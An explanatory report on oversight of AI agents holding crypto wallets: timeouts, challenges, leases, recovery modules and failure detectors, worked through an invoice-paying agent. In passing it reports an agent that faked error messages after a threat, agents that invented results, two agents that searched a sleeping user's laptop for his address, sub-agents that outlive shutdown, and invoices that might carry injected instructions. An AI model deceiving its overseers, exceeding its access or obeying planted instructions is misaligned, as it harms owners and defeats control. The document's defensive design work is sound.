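IPTF reports windows from 36 hours at Argent to 14 days for a module made by Candide, a wallet developer. *Introducing Candide's Social Recovery Module* (Capezza, 2024) gave 14 days as the default, but Candide's *Social Recovery Module SDK Reference* now sets three days unless a developer chooses seven or 14. Cometh's *Social recovery* gives a default of 24 hours, after which the request can be used until it expires at seven days. Argent's accounts on Starknet, a different network, had a one-week window, according to Consensys Diligence's *Argent Account & Multisig for StarkNet* (2023).

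A short cancellation window lets someone who has lost a key regain the wallet sooner, while a long one gives an owner more time to stop an illegitimate recovery. The extra time helps only if the owner knows that a recovery has started. Consensys Diligence warns that owners have to watch their accounts and react quickly, and Candide's *Complete Recovery Flow Guide* advises developers to set up alerts.

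These wallets also differ over who can cancel. In Candide's *Account Recovery*, the owner can do so alone. This protects the owner against hostile guardians, but a thief who has copied the owner's key can cancel every attempt to rescue the wallet. Argent requires a majority of the owner and guardians together:

signatures needed to cancel = (N + 1) / 2, rounded up

With three guardians, two can start a recovery, and the owner needs the third to cancel it. This prevents a thief with only the owner's key from stopping the guardians, but it also means an honest owner can't stop them alone and will lose the wallet if the third guardian is asleep, has lost a key or sides with the others.

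In the contract that Candide published in *Making Ethereum Accounts Recoverable*, a new request can replace a pending one only if more guardians approve it, so a small group can't keep restarting the waiting period. An earlier version of Candide's module let a pending recovery continue even after the owner removed the guardians who proposed it. The current version cancels the recovery whenever the owner changes the guardians.

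### A common interface without a required window

Each wallet has its own recovery functions, so software written for one may not work with another. *ERC-7947* (Chystiakov, 2025), a draft Ethereum standard, proposes a common interface. Its central idea is the recovery provider, a separate contract that checks whether someone has proved the right to take over.

The owner adds a provider to the account, which then calls the provider's `subscribe` function to store data such as the fingerprint of a secret. To recover the account, someone calls `recoverOwnership` with the new owner's address, the chosen provider and a proof. The account checks that the provider is on its list, calls the provider to verify the proof, and changes the owner if the proof is valid. The provider must prevent anyone from using the same proof twice.

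For the invoice agent, the provider could be a contract that accepts the finance director's signature only after a challenge goes unanswered. But the interface doesn't require a challenge, a period of silence or a cancellation window. An account that follows the standard could still get a new owner in one transaction, so the company would have to examine the provider's code before relying on it.

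Chystiakov warns that a user might be tricked into adding a malicious provider, which could then accept a false proof and take the whole account. An agent that reads invoices from strangers faces a similar risk, since an invoice might contain instructions to add such a provider. The draft leaves it to each account's developer to restrict who can add providers, and the invoice agent should not have that permission.

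### When an agent has to answer

Developers built these tools for human key holders, who sleep, travel and misplace devices. In a test in January 2026, the ENS council collected the four signatures it needed within two hours and heard from all eight members in less than two days. An agent could answer within seconds at any hour, so a response period of a few minutes might seem long enough.

But the answer still has to reach the blockchain. Networks such as Optimism have a related problem, because they publish results on Ethereum and allow a period in which anyone can dispute them. *Optimistic rollups, the challenge period and strong censorship attacks*, a forum post, argues that the length of this period doesn't depend on how long the dispute itself takes. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update* recommends at least five days for networks at an intermediate stage of development, with one day to overcome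 attackers who pay to keep transactions out and four for network delays. A $50,000 wallet is a much less attractive target than a whole network, so five days would probably be too long. But with a ten-minute period, a working agent could lose its wallet because of ordinary congestion.

The response period also gives people time to repair the agent. If its server has lost its connection, the agent can't answer until an engineer sees the alert and fixes the problem. A 48-hour period that starts on Friday evening may end before anyone is back at work.

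An agent's answer to a challenge may also be weaker evidence than a multisig's. A multisig needs the same signatures to answer as to make a payment, so an answer shows that it can still make payments. An agent's answer, like its heartbeats, could come from a simple script that keeps running after the AI model has stopped. A thief who had copied the agent's key could also answer, because the agent has no honest co-signers who could refuse.

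The company could get better evidence by making the challenge part of the agent's normal work. The director might send a $1 invoice from a test supplier, with a random reference number that the wallet's contract also records, and the agent would answer by paying it. To do this, the agent has to receive, read and approve the invoice, then sign the payment. Because the number is new each time, nobody could prepare the answer in advance, though a thief with the agent's signing key could still pay the invoice. The company would have to register the test supplier beforehand, since a careful agent should reject invoices from unknown suppliers.

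### Heartbeats and answers on demand

Unlike challenges, heartbeats reveal a failure even when nobody suspects one. But an agent that sends a heartbeat every hour makes 8,760 transactions a year, while an agent that answers challenges only needs to send a transaction when someone challenges it.

Rhinestone's *Deadman Switch*, an add-on for smart-contract accounts, records the time whenever anyone uses the account, so it needs no separate heartbeat. The nominee can take over after a set period of inactivity. This would suit an agent that trades every few minutes, but with a 72-hour limit, the nominee could take over a working invoice agent that had no bills to pay for three days. Base, another network built on Ethereum, asks the members of its security council to sign a message at regular intervals. Scheduled checks like this can reveal a lost key before an emergency, but they show only that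 the member had the key on that day.

Heartbeats and challenges work well together if the nominee uses missed heartbeats to decide when to issue a challenge, and the result of the challenge determines whether control moves. How many missed heartbeats should cause concern depends on how often the agent misses them in normal operation.

### The invoice agent with a challenge

Suppose the company redesigns the wallet this way. The agent still sends hourly heartbeats, but missing two in a row now only alerts the director and the engineers. The director can issue a challenge at any time, even while heartbeats are arriving, and the agent then has 48 hours to pay the $1 test invoice. The wallet stays usable throughout. A late payment still cancels the challenge if the director hasn't yet claimed the wallet.

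As before, the last heartbeat arrives at 09:00 on Monday. The director gets the alert at 11:00 and issues the challenge immediately in every case, except where the table shows otherwise.

| What has happened | With a 72-hour timeout | With a 48-hour challenge |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has crashed for good | She can take over on Thursday at 09:00 | She can take over on Wednesday at 11:00 |
| The agent has crashed, but she first looks on Thursday at 09:00 | She can take over at once | She has to wait until Saturday at 09:00 |
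| Only the heartbeats have failed | She can take over a working agent on Thursday | The agent pays the test invoice and keeps the wallet |
| The server is offline until noon on Wednesday | The agent returns in time | She can take over during the last hour of the outage |
| The model has stopped, but a script still sends heartbeats | She can never take over | Once suppliers complain, she can issue a challenge and take over 48 hours later |
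| A thief has copied the key and keeps the agent's signals going | She can never take over | The thief pays the test invoice and keeps access |

The challenge works better when the heartbeats are misleading, whether they have stopped on a healthy agent or continued after the model failed. It is also faster if the director is paying attention. The timeout handles a long outage better, and it gives a slow director immediate access on Thursday. Neither protects the money from a thief who makes the agent appear to be working normally.

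The redesign also gives the director more power over a working agent. She could issue a new challenge as soon as the agent answered the last one, keeping one open nearly all the time, and take over the first time the agent was offline for 48 hours. The agent would then have less protection than under the original 72-hour timeout. The company could require a day of missed heartbeats before each challenge, but then the director could no longer challenge an agent whose heartbeat script kept running after its model had stopped.

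## Human authority that never lapses, and agent authority that must be renewed

Timeouts and challenges leave the agent in control until there is evidence that it has failed. Other designs keep the company in control throughout and give the agent a limited power to spend. The company can withdraw that power at any time, and in the strictest versions it expires unless someone renews it.

### The case against waiting

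The company put the $50,000 in the wallet, owes the suppliers, and is responsible for any payment that goes wrong. So a suspicious payment gives the director a good reason to act at once, whether or not the heartbeats are arriving.

A mistaken suspension is also easier to undo than a wrongful takeover. The owner can restore the agent's spending power with one transaction, though some bills are paid a few hours late. She can therefore suspend an agent on a suspicion too weak to justify a takeover.

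Because the agent's authority must be renewed, its spending power ends at a time everyone knows in advance, even if nobody acts. This holds whether the agent has crashed, a thief has its key, or the director is away.

Blockchains don't work this way by default. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* points out that no key expires when its owner dies, and that the network can't distinguish a dead owner from a sleeping one. The paper describes a hypothetical registry of deaths that would pass agents on to heirs, and explains how criminals could exploit it by bribing witnesses to declare a living owner dead, or by killing an owner to trigger the transfer. Letting authority expire requires no proof of death and transfers no money to anyone, so it doesn't reward these attacks.

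### How a lease works

Expiring authority of this kind is called a lease, an idea from file storage. Workstations kept local copies of files to save time, but a copy went out of date when somebody changed the original, and a crashed workstation couldn't confirm that it had stopped using its copy. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed that the file server give each workstation specified rights for a limited period.

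1. Grant: the workstation fetches a file and receives a lease of, say, ten seconds. During that time the server lets nobody change the file without the workstation's approval.
2. Use: if the workstation needs the file again five seconds later, it reads its own copy without contacting the server.
3. Renewal: after ten seconds, the workstation has to extend the lease before reading the file again, and it receives the new version if there is one.
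4. Expiry: if someone wants to change the file and the workstation doesn't answer, the server waits for the lease to end and then makes the change.

The server never has to find out why a workstation is silent. Gray and Cheriton contrast leases with an older Xerox system, in which a timeout set the minimum time before another user could break a lock. ERC-8181's timeout is also a minimum. It sets when the director may step in but, unlike a lease, doesn't limit how long the agent can keep spending.

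Both sides have to agree roughly on when the lease ends. The workstation receives it slightly after the server has started counting, so it can safely use less than the full term:

t_c = max(0, t_s − (m_prop + 2m_proc) − ε)

Here t_s is the term the server grants, m_prop is the time a message takes to travel, m_proc is the time each end takes to process it, and ε is an allowance for clock error. If the server's clock runs fast, the server may change a file while the workstation still relies on its lease. If the workstation's clock runs slow, the workstation may keep using an expired lease. The opposite errors only cause extra messages.

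For the invoice agent, the wallet contract takes the server's place and checks the time itself. It rejects payments that arrive after the lease ends, so an agent with a slow clock can't overspend. The agent still needs to leave a margin. If it allows ten minutes for a payment to reach the blockchain and one minute for clock error, it should send its last payment by 08:49 under a lease that ends at 09:00.

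The director needs a margin as well. Suppose her clock is five minutes fast and she starts paying overdue invoices by hand when it shows 09:00. The agent could still pay the same invoices in the five minutes it has left. She can prevent this by revoking the agent's power before she pays anything.

### What a 24-hour lease limits

Let the company grant spending power for 24 hours at a time, with a limit of $2,000 a day. The director renews the lease at 09:00 on Monday and then loses contact with the agent. The wallet rejects every payment after 09:00 on Tuesday, whoever signs it. If the limit applies to any period of 24 hours, the most that can leave the wallet after the last renewal is:

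$2,000 per day × 1 day = $2,000

That is 4% of the $50,000. If the limit resets at midnight instead, a thief could take $2,000 on Monday evening and another $2,000 early on Tuesday.

The bound depends on both the lease and the limit. A thief could empty the wallet in 25 days if there were only a limit, or in one payment if there were only a lease.

A longer lease needs less frequent attention but allows larger losses. The table assumes that the director tries to renew every morning.

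| Length of lease | Renewals she can miss in a row | Most that can leave, limit over any 24 hours | Most that can leave, limit resets at midnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 0 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| 48 hours | 1 | $4,000 | $6,000 |
| 72 hours | 2 | $6,000 | $8,000 |
| 7 days | 6 | $14,000 | $16,000 |

Gray and Cheriton found that short leases gave most of the benefit. If a workstation reads a file R times a second and nobody else uses the file, a lease of t_c seconds cuts the messages to 1/(1 + R × t_c) of the number needed to check before every read. In a recording of activity on their own system, R was 0.864, so a ten-second lease would cut messages to 1/(1 + 8.64), or about 10%. A simulation using the recording gave a similar result, and longer leases saved little more.

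Approvals follow the same pattern. If the agent pays 12 invoices a day and the director approves each one, she makes 84 decisions a week. A daily lease reduces that to seven and a weekly lease to one. Switching from a daily to a weekly lease saves her only six more decisions but raises the possible loss from $2,000 to $14,000.

The bound also assumes that the renewals stop. If the director renews every morning without looking at the payments, a thief can take $2,000 a day until she notices. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, warns that repeated approval requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex. It suggests adding known errors to the approvals to see whether people catch them. The company could occasionally put a fake payment in the director's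 morning list and check whether she questions it before renewing.

### Owner and operator keys on TON

The TON blockchain's wallet for agents separates the owner's authority from the agent's. According to TON's *Agentic wallet contracts*, the agent creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. The user then sets up the wallet from an ordinary account and supplies the agent's public key. The wallet stores the user's address as its owner and the agent's public key as its operator key.

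The agent can make payments with the operator key, but the owner can withdraw the money, replace the key, or deactivate the agent by setting the key to zero. The owner can do this at any time, without waiting for a timeout or giving a reason.

Neither the owner's authority nor the agent's ever lapses in this design. TON describes no end date or spending limit for the operator key and warns that an agent could spend the whole balance before its owner reacts. It advises users to deposit only what they can afford to lose.

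The company could follow this advice by topping the agent's wallet up to $2,000 each morning and keeping the rest elsewhere. It could then lose at most $2,000 after the last top-up, as with the lease. But the operator key would keep working, so a thief who found it a year later could take whatever was left. The wallet is also an unaudited developer preview, and TON tells users to experiment on its test network.

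### Policies with an end date

*ERC-8196* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026), an Ethereum standard, sets an end date for the agent's authority. Ethereum's standards site lists it as Final, so its wording is settled, but that status doesn't mean wallets use it.

The owner registers a policy that names the agent and sets the actions it may take, the contracts it may deal with, a maximum value per transaction, and a start and end time. To make a payment, the agent signs it together with a fingerprint of the policy, and the wallet checks the payment against the policy before carrying it out. The wallet must also look up the agent's risk score under a companion standard, *ERC-8126*, and refuse the payment if the score is too high. The `revokePolicy` function ends the agent's authority early. Cronian and Johnson justify the design on the principle that users should have the final say over their agents.

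A 24-hour policy resembles the lease in the example, but the daily limit is optional. If the company set a maximum of $500 per payment but no daily limit, the agent could spend the full $50,000 in 100 payments before the policy expired.

The limits may also miss some payments because the standard counts value in wei, the smallest unit of Ethereum's own currency. A stablecoin payment usually moves none of that currency, so a wallet that applied the limit literally would count a $10,000 stablecoin payment as zero.

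The standard also has no function for extending a policy, so the director would have to register a new one each morning. If she did so at 08:00 and the old policy ran until 09:00, the agent would have two policies for an hour, each with its own $2,000 allowance. The standard doesn't require wallets to add up spending across policies. It requires every policy to have an end date, but states only that wallets "should" enforce expiry checks. Before relying on such a wallet, the company should let a test policy expire and confirm that the next payment fails.

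### Olas's recovery module

Olas is a protocol for agent services that several operators can run together. Each operator runs one or more copies of the agent, and the copies share a multisig. A service with four copies might require three signatures for a payment. Olas offers a recovery module for this multisig, and the module's name might suggest a dead man's switch.

An agent's silence doesn't trigger the module. According to Olas' command reference, *autonomy service*, only a service's owner can run `recover-multisig`. The owner must have deployed the service with the module, and the service must be in the Pre-Registration state, which it re-enters only after shutting down. The commands have a `--timeout` option, but it applies to the software's interactions with the blockchain.

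In Olas' *Manage the life cycle of a service*, the owner herself starts the change of state by terminating the running service. A step called unbonding then releases the operators' copies and returns the service to Pre-Registration. The copies should hand the multisig over after the termination. If they haven't, the owner can reclaim it through the module.

The guide assigns the unbonding to the owner, but the command reference describes it as something the operators have done. If the operators have to do it, a missing operator could delay an emergency recovery.

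An owner who suspects her agents of theft may not be able to stop them by terminating the service, because the copies apparently keep their keys to the multisig until the handover. Three hostile copies could empty the account before then. The module is better suited to copies that have crashed or lost their keys.

It also depends on the owner keeping her own key. Code4rena's *Olas audit details*, the rules for a public security review in early 2026, included the recovery module but excluded losses caused by users losing the keys to their services. An owner without her key can't terminate the service, so she can't put it in the state the module requires. Tangle's *Service Lifecycle* describes a protocol closer to a lease, in which each service has a set lifetime and expires unless renewed.

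### Agents that outlast their supervisor

An agent can also lose its controller when that controller is another agent. Suppose the invoice agent starts a second agent to chase missing receipts, and the director then shuts down the first. The second may keep running without anyone knowing. Reid and colleagues recommend that a supervising agent pass a shutdown on to every agent it has started, and that each agent have a time limit so that it stops by itself if the message never arrives. They also suggest caps on the number of agents and the resources they use. They base these recommendations on an analysis of how such systems fail and report no trial of them.

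For a time limit to work, no agent should be able to grant a lease that outlasts its own. Otherwise, the invoice agent could give the receipt agent a fresh 24 hours at 08:55 on Tuesday, and the receipt agent would run until 08:55 on Wednesday, almost a day after the invoice agent's lease had ended. Just before then, the receipt agent could start a third agent in the same way, and so on indefinitely.

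*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) favours keeping a permanent record of each agent's identity while granting the agent only narrow, short-lived authority. It lists events that should end the authority early, including a leaked credential, a change of model and tampering with the agent's memory. Practice seems to lag well behind this advice. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on continuously running agents, found almost no work on retiring an agent's credentials once its authority has lapsed.

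*Always-On Agents* also describes a danger in restarting an agent after a lapse. An agent restored from a backup may repeat an action with slightly different wording, and the receiving system then treats it as a new request. The invoice agent could pay Monday's suppliers again on Wednesday. The wallet can prevent this by recording each paid invoice's number and rejecting any repeat payment.

### When the human is the one who goes silent

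The main objection to leases is that they require the human to keep proving she is there. If the director misses a renewal because she has flu, oversleeps or loses her phone, a working agent stops paying bills. An agent that could run continuously is then only as reliable as the person who renews its lease. The harm is greater when people depend on the agent's work, such as keeping a vaccine store cold.

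Ordinary human silence can easily look like an emergency to an agent. On 2 October 2026, an X user who posts as "Grok's Therapist" described what two agents had done while the user slept. The agents ran on the user's laptop with OpenClaw, an open-source program for personal AI assistants. According to NDTV, the user had been ill and went to bed without telling the agents. At about 11 p.m., one agent asked the other whether it had heard from the user.

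Over the next six hours, each agent reportedly sent the user more than 60 messages. They searched the laptop for contact details, found the user's address and looked for ways to reach emergency services, but they couldn't make phone calls. According to Heute's *KI-Agenten sorgten sich um schlafenden User*, an agent asked the user in one message to reply with an emoji as a sign of life. The user later gave the agents the ability to make calls.

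This account comes from one user, who posted screenshots, and neither outlet describes an independent check. No lease was involved, and the agents lost no authority. But they reacted to an ordinary night's sleep, and a six-hour lease would have expired in the same time. The search of the laptop also suggests that the key that renews an agent's lease should be on a different device, because an agent looking through files for a way to reach a silent person could find it.

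### Renewers, stages and a safe resting state

An accidental lapse is much less likely when more than one person can renew the lease. If the director is unavailable on one day in 20, a 24-hour lease that only she can renew will lapse about 18 times a year. If any of three people can renew it, and each is unavailable that often, all three will be unavailable on one day in 8,000 (20 × 20 × 20), or about once in 22 years. The one-in-20 rate is invented, and the calculation assumes that absences are independent. A public holiday or a failure of the company's login system could make all three unavailable at once.

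Extra renewers also give a thief more keys to steal. The company can limit the damage by letting renewers extend the lease but not raise the limit, withdraw money or undo a revocation. Neither TON's wallet nor ERC-8196 defines a role like this, so the company would have to build it. Renewers with such narrow powers couldn't replace an owner who had died or permanently lost her key. ChainSecurity's audit *Unstoppable Wallet* describes a wallet that passes to an heir after the owner has been inactive for a set period.

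A lease doesn't have to end all at once either. ERC-8196 policies have a start time, so the director could register two on Monday morning. The first would allow $2,000 a day until 09:00 on Tuesday. The second would begin at that moment and allow $500 a day for two more days, only for suppliers the business can't do without. If she returned on Tuesday, she would revoke the second policy and register a new pair. If she didn't, the most that could leave the wallet is:

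$2,000 + (2 × $500) = $3,000

A 72-hour lease at full power would allow the agent to spend $6,000. After Thursday morning the agent could no longer pay anyone, but it could still read invoices and send alerts, because neither requires a signature from the wallet.

The company also has to decide what should happen once all the agent's powers have lapsed. It can make a lapse safer by paying its rent and electricity through its bank and agreeing a few days' grace with its suppliers. A lapse would then cost some late fees. An agent that trades needs more preparation, because it can't sell a falling asset after its lease has ended. It should reduce risky positions while it still has the authority.

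Cooling in the vaccine store must never lapse, so an ordinary thermostat should hold the temperature whatever happens to the agent. The agent's lease should cover only the authority to change the thermostat's setting.

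## How to tell silence from normal operation

A lease expires whether or not the agent has failed, so the company doesn't need to know why the agent is silent, but a nominee does because a takeover is hard to undo.

### What can stop the heartbeats

The invoice agent sends its heartbeats as blockchain transactions, so a missing heartbeat can have several causes. The agent may have stopped running, or it may be running but not have sent the heartbeat. It may lack the key it needs to sign the transaction or enough of the network's currency to pay the fee. The transaction may not have gone through, or someone may have misread the record. All of these faults look the same to the person monitoring the agent.

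| Cause of the silence | State of the agent | What would end the silence |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Stopped | A restart, if the cause was temporary |
| Network fault | Running, but cut off | The connection comes back |
| Unpaid transaction fee | Running, but unable to send heartbeats or payments | Someone sends its account a few dollars |
| Long task | Running and busy | The task ends |
| Planned idleness | Resting or switched off on purpose | The schedule |
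| Lost key | Running, but unable to sign | A new key, which requires a takeover |
| Failed monitor | Working normally | Someone repairs the monitor |

Only a lost key always requires a takeover. A crash requires one if nobody can restart the agent with its key. In the other cases, the director should wait or make a small repair.

An unpaid fee is the easiest cause of silence to overlook. Suppose each heartbeat costs one cent and the company gives the agent $50 for fees. The money covers 5,000 hourly heartbeats, so the agent falls silent after 208 days even if it is working normally, and sooner if it also pays fees on its payments. Account balances are public on most blockchains, so the director can check for this before she claims anything.

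A long task is harder to rule out. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) notes that an agent decides while running how many times to call its model, so nobody can calculate its maximum running time in advance. An invoice with 400 pages of attachments might keep the agent busy far longer than its developers expected.

A monitor can easily handle planned idleness if it has the plan. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes a scheduler that restarts stalled sessions only during set active hours. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format in which agents report their condition to a status server. Under this draft, an agent sends a sign-off message before a planned shutdown, and the server lists it as "offline". If the agent goes quiet without signing off, the server lists it as "unreachable" after 2.5 times its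 normal heartbeat interval. A wallet contract could accept a similar notice, but it should cap the length of a pause, because a thief with the agent's key could otherwise announce one lasting years.

The draft also lets the server check for a reporting fault when an agent misses its deadline, by sending one request to a web address that the agent registered earlier. If the agent answers, the server records that the agent is running but its reports are failing. This works only for agents that accept incoming connections, which many company networks block.

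Even an error message doesn't prove a crash. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) describes a banking agent built on GPT-4o that invented three error messages after a user threatened it, then carried on normally.

### Why nobody can be certain

In an asynchronous network, there is no upper limit on how long messages can take to arrive or computers can take to respond. *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector* (Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues, 2004) points out that nobody can distinguish a crashed process from a very slow one in such a network.

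Suppose the director has a rule that declares the agent dead after 72 silent hours. In one case, the agent crashed at 09:01 on Monday. In another, it is working normally, but every message it sends takes 80 hours to arrive. By Thursday morning she has received the same messages in both cases, so her rule must produce the same result in both, and that result is wrong in one. A 100-hour rule fails in the same way if messages take 110 hours. Sending the agent a challenge doesn't solve the problem, because its answer may also be late.

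Chandra and Toueg gave the first formal account of detectors that work within this limit, according to Chen, Toueg and Aguilera (2000), in *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors*. An unreliable failure detector keeps a list of processes that it suspects of having crashed. It can make mistakes, and it can remove a process from the list later. Chandra and Toueg judge a detector by two properties:

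- Completeness: the detector eventually suspects every process that has crashed, and goes on suspecting it.
- Accuracy: the detector doesn't suspect processes that are still running.

A detector can easily achieve completeness alone by suspecting every agent, or accuracy alone by suspecting none. When the agent controls a wallet, failing to suspect an agent that has failed (a lapse in completeness) leads to a missed takeover, and suspecting one that is still working (a lapse in accuracy) leads to a wrongful takeover.

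Hayashibara and colleagues describe an "eventually perfect" detector, which may wrongly flag healthy processes as crashed for a while but stops doing so after some unknown time. A group of computers can use it to reach a shared decision even if some of them crash. It isn't enough for a takeover, because the director can't know whether the period of mistakes has ended. When a detector wrongly flags a server, the next heartbeat corrects the mistake, but a heartbeat that arrives after the director has claimed the wallet doesn't reverse the claim.

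Chen and colleagues replace "eventually" with three quantities that an engineer can measure. Detection time is the delay between a crash and the start of lasting suspicion. The mistake rate is how often the detector starts to suspect a healthy process, and the mistake duration is how long the detector takes to correct itself. For recovery, the mistake rate matters most, because each mistake gives the director a chance to take over a working agent. A detector that wrongly suspects the invoice agent for an hour every month is right about 99.9% of the time, but it creates 12 such chances a year.

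Chen and colleagues also found a flaw in the usual way of timing heartbeats, which starts a new countdown whenever a heartbeat arrives. Suppose the agent sends its last heartbeat at 09:00 on Monday and crashes a minute later, but congestion holds up the transaction until 15:00. A contract that counts from arrival makes the director wait until 15:00 on Thursday. Their method sets each deadline from the time when the agent was due to send the heartbeat:

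τ_i = σ_i + δ

Here σ_i is the sending time of heartbeat i, δ is a fixed allowance, and τ_i is the deadline by which heartbeat i or a later one must have arrived. The detector detects a crash within η + δ, where η is the interval between heartbeats. With an interval of one hour and an allowance of 71 hours, the director can act at 09:00 on Thursday, however late the last heartbeat arrived. This requires each heartbeat to include its number. Chen and colleagues proved that no other detector with the same heartbeat rate and the same limit on detection time is more likely to be right at a random moment.

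### What each signal proves

Better timing can't make up for a weak signal. The signals an agent might send differ in how much has to be working to produce them.

| Signal | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bare ping | Something at the agent's network address answered | Who answered, and whether the agent can sign or work |
| Signed heartbeat | Something with access to the key made the signature | Whether that was the agent, a script or a thief |
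| Hardware attestation | A known program is loaded in a genuine TEE | Whether the program is getting anything done |
| Completed work | The agent could read, decide and sign | Whether the work was correct, and whether a pause means failure or a lack of work |
| Account activity | The key signed a transaction that the network recorded | Who used the key, and whether an inactive account has failed or is idle |

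A server's operating system can answer a ping after the agent's program has crashed, so a successful ping is poor evidence that the agent is alive. But a ping can help locate the fault once the heartbeats have stopped. If it fails, the director should suspect the server or the network. If it succeeds, the fault is more likely to be in the agent, its key or its fee account.

A signature shows that somebody used the key but not when. Someone who had stored a week of signed heartbeats could release one every hour after the agent stopped. The contract can prevent this by accepting each serial number only once and requiring each message to include a recent block's fingerprint, which nobody could have known in advance. Attestations need the same protection, and they cover only what runs inside the TEE. Many agents call a model on another company's servers, and the program in the TEE can produce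 valid attestations while those calls all fail.

Completed work is the strongest of these signals, because the whole agent has to function to produce it. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested ways of spotting failed runs from agents' step-by-step records. A simple check for whether the agent had completed its task caught all seven runs that had silently stopped. Monitors that looked for unusual behaviour caught only one of three runs in which the agent had invented its results. The samples are tiny, but they fit the expectation that missing work is good evidence that an agent has stopped. Finished work is much weaker evidence that the agent is doing its job properly, because the agent may have invented the results.

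Completed work is also an irregular signal, because an agent with no invoices has nothing to complete. Gosmar and colleagues address this by having the agent report its open tasks and a counter that it increases after every step, such as a model call. The server marks the agent as "stalled" only if a task is under way and the counter hasn't changed for a set time. A task waiting for a person's approval doesn't count as under way.

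Both reports come from the agent itself, though. *Towards an Agent Operating System* argues that traditional failure detection assumes a program reports its own condition truthfully, and that agents break this assumption. The company can instead get the open invoices from its accounting system and the payments from the blockchain. If an approved invoice has been waiting for two days and the wallet has made no payments, something is wrong, whatever the agent reports.

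Developers also have to choose which part of the agent sends the heartbeats. Gosmar and colleagues recommend the main loop, which does the work, so that heartbeats stop if the work stops. But then a long model call can look like a crash. A separate part of the program could send heartbeats during the call, but it would also keep sending them if the main loop froze permanently. For a switch that hands over money, the main loop is the better choice, as long as the timeout is longer than any task the company has seen.

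### An unchanged transaction count

Conveniently, the blockchain already records account activity. *InheritableEOA*, a proposal on an Ethereum developers' forum, uses this record to detect lost keys. It applies to ordinary Ethereum accounts, each of which has a count of the transactions it has sent, called a nonce.

The owner sets this up with two transactions. One attaches the proposal's code to the account through an Ethereum feature called EIP-7702, and the other names an inheritor and sets a delay. If the owner later disappears, the inheritor has to prove that the count was the same at the start and end of the delay. Because the count can only go up, this means that the account sent nothing in between. The contract checks the proof against the fingerprint that Ethereum publishes of all its accounts, so nobody has to trust a witness or a monitoring service.

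Any transaction from the original key cancels the claim, so normal use of the account protects the owner even if a thief has stolen the inheritor's key. The developer reports testing the contract on a simulated local blockchain.

Suppose the company applied this test to the account that signs the invoice agent's transactions. As with Rhinestone's add-on, a few days without bills could make a healthy agent look dead, but hourly heartbeat transactions would prevent this by raising the count. The count would still stop rising if the fee account were empty, or if a relay service submitted the agent's signed payments from its own account, because the relay's count would rise instead.

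The proposal is explicitly for lost keys and not for stolen ones, since a thief's transactions raise the count just as the owner's do.

### Learning an agent's normal rhythm

A two-hour gap may be alarming in one agent and routine in another, but a fixed timeout handles both the same way. Adaptive detectors compare each silence with the agent's own history.

The phi accrual detector of Hayashibara and colleagues calculates a level of suspicion that rises as the silence goes on. It records the intervals between recent heartbeats, works out their mean and variance, and fits a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. It then calculates:

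φ(t_now) = −log₁₀(P_later(t_now − T_last))

T_last is when the latest heartbeat arrived, t_now is the current time, and P_later(t) is the probability that a gap between heartbeats lasts longer than t. A φ of 1 means that one gap in 10 would last as long as the current one, a φ of 2 means one in 100, and a φ of 3 means one in 1,000.

The table shows when an invented agent would reach each level if its heartbeats arrived every 60 minutes on average. The standard deviation measures how much the intervals vary.

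| φ | Share of normal gaps that last this long | Standard deviation of 2 minutes | Standard deviation of 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 62.6 minutes | 72.8 minutes |
| 2 | 1% | 64.7 minutes | 83.3 minutes |
| 3 | 0.1% | 66.2 minutes | 90.9 minutes |

The detector waits longer for an agent with irregular heartbeats, without anyone changing a setting. Software for coordinating groups of servers still uses this method. Hazelcast's *Phi Accrual Failure Detector* explains that a slow or unreliable network automatically lengthens the wait, and Apache Pekko's *Phi Accrual Failure Detector* gives the same formula and a default heartbeat interval of one second.

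Hayashibara and colleagues suggest different responses at different levels of suspicion. In their example, a computer that hands out jobs stops sending new ones to a silent worker at a low threshold, gives its unfinished jobs to others at a moderate one, and removes it from the list of workers at a high one. Similarly, the company could first alert an engineer, then freeze large payments, and only then let the director claim the wallet.

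φ measures how rarely a normal gap between heartbeats lasts as long as the current silence, not the probability that the agent has died. At a threshold of φ = 2, the detector reacts to 1% of normal gaps. An agent with hourly heartbeats has 8,760 gaps a year, so the detector would raise about 88 false alarms a year. If the agent failed twice a year, about 98% of the alarms would be false. Fewer than one false alarm a decade would require a threshold of about φ = 5.

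Even this assumes that the gaps follow a bell curve, which describes late heartbeats much better than lost ones. If the regular agent in the table misses one heartbeat, the gap reaches 120 minutes, which is 30 standard deviations above the mean. The formula gives a φ of about 197, which would make the gap practically impossible, but a single lost transaction could cause it. Hayashibara and colleagues saw a milder version of this in their test. Single lost heartbeats kept causing false suspicions until the threshold was between 8 and 12, although in theory a threshold of 8 should be wrong only about once in 100 million gaps.

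If a detector learns from past heartbeats how long a normal silence lasts, a hostile agent or a thief with its key could send heartbeats a little later each day, and the detector would gradually accept longer silences. A wallet contract should therefore keep a fixed maximum silence, and only the alerts should adapt.

Marcus, a program that coordinates teams of software-writing agents, extends an agent's lease on its current task whenever the agent makes a request to one of Marcus's tools. It doesn't ask agents for heartbeats, according to its *Resilience and Task Recovery System*. The length of the lease depends on progress. An agent that hasn't reported any progress has 80 seconds, including a grace period, because failures at startup are common. An agent between 25% and 75% of the way through a task has 150 seconds, to protect work in progress, and one past 75% has 75 seconds.

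When a lease runs out, Marcus compares the length of the silence with 1.5 times the median interval between the agent's progress reports. If the silence is shorter than that, Marcus extends the grace period and checks again later. An agent that normally reports every minute therefore loses its task only after 90 seconds of silence, and one that reports every three minutes loses it only after four and a half minutes.

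A limit of 1.5 times the median gap between reports suits agents that report at regular intervals. If an agent reported at random moments, with exponentially distributed gaps, about 35% of the gaps would exceed that limit. Invoices are irregular in this way. An agent that typically makes a payment every two hours, but only during the day, would exceed a three-hour limit every night.

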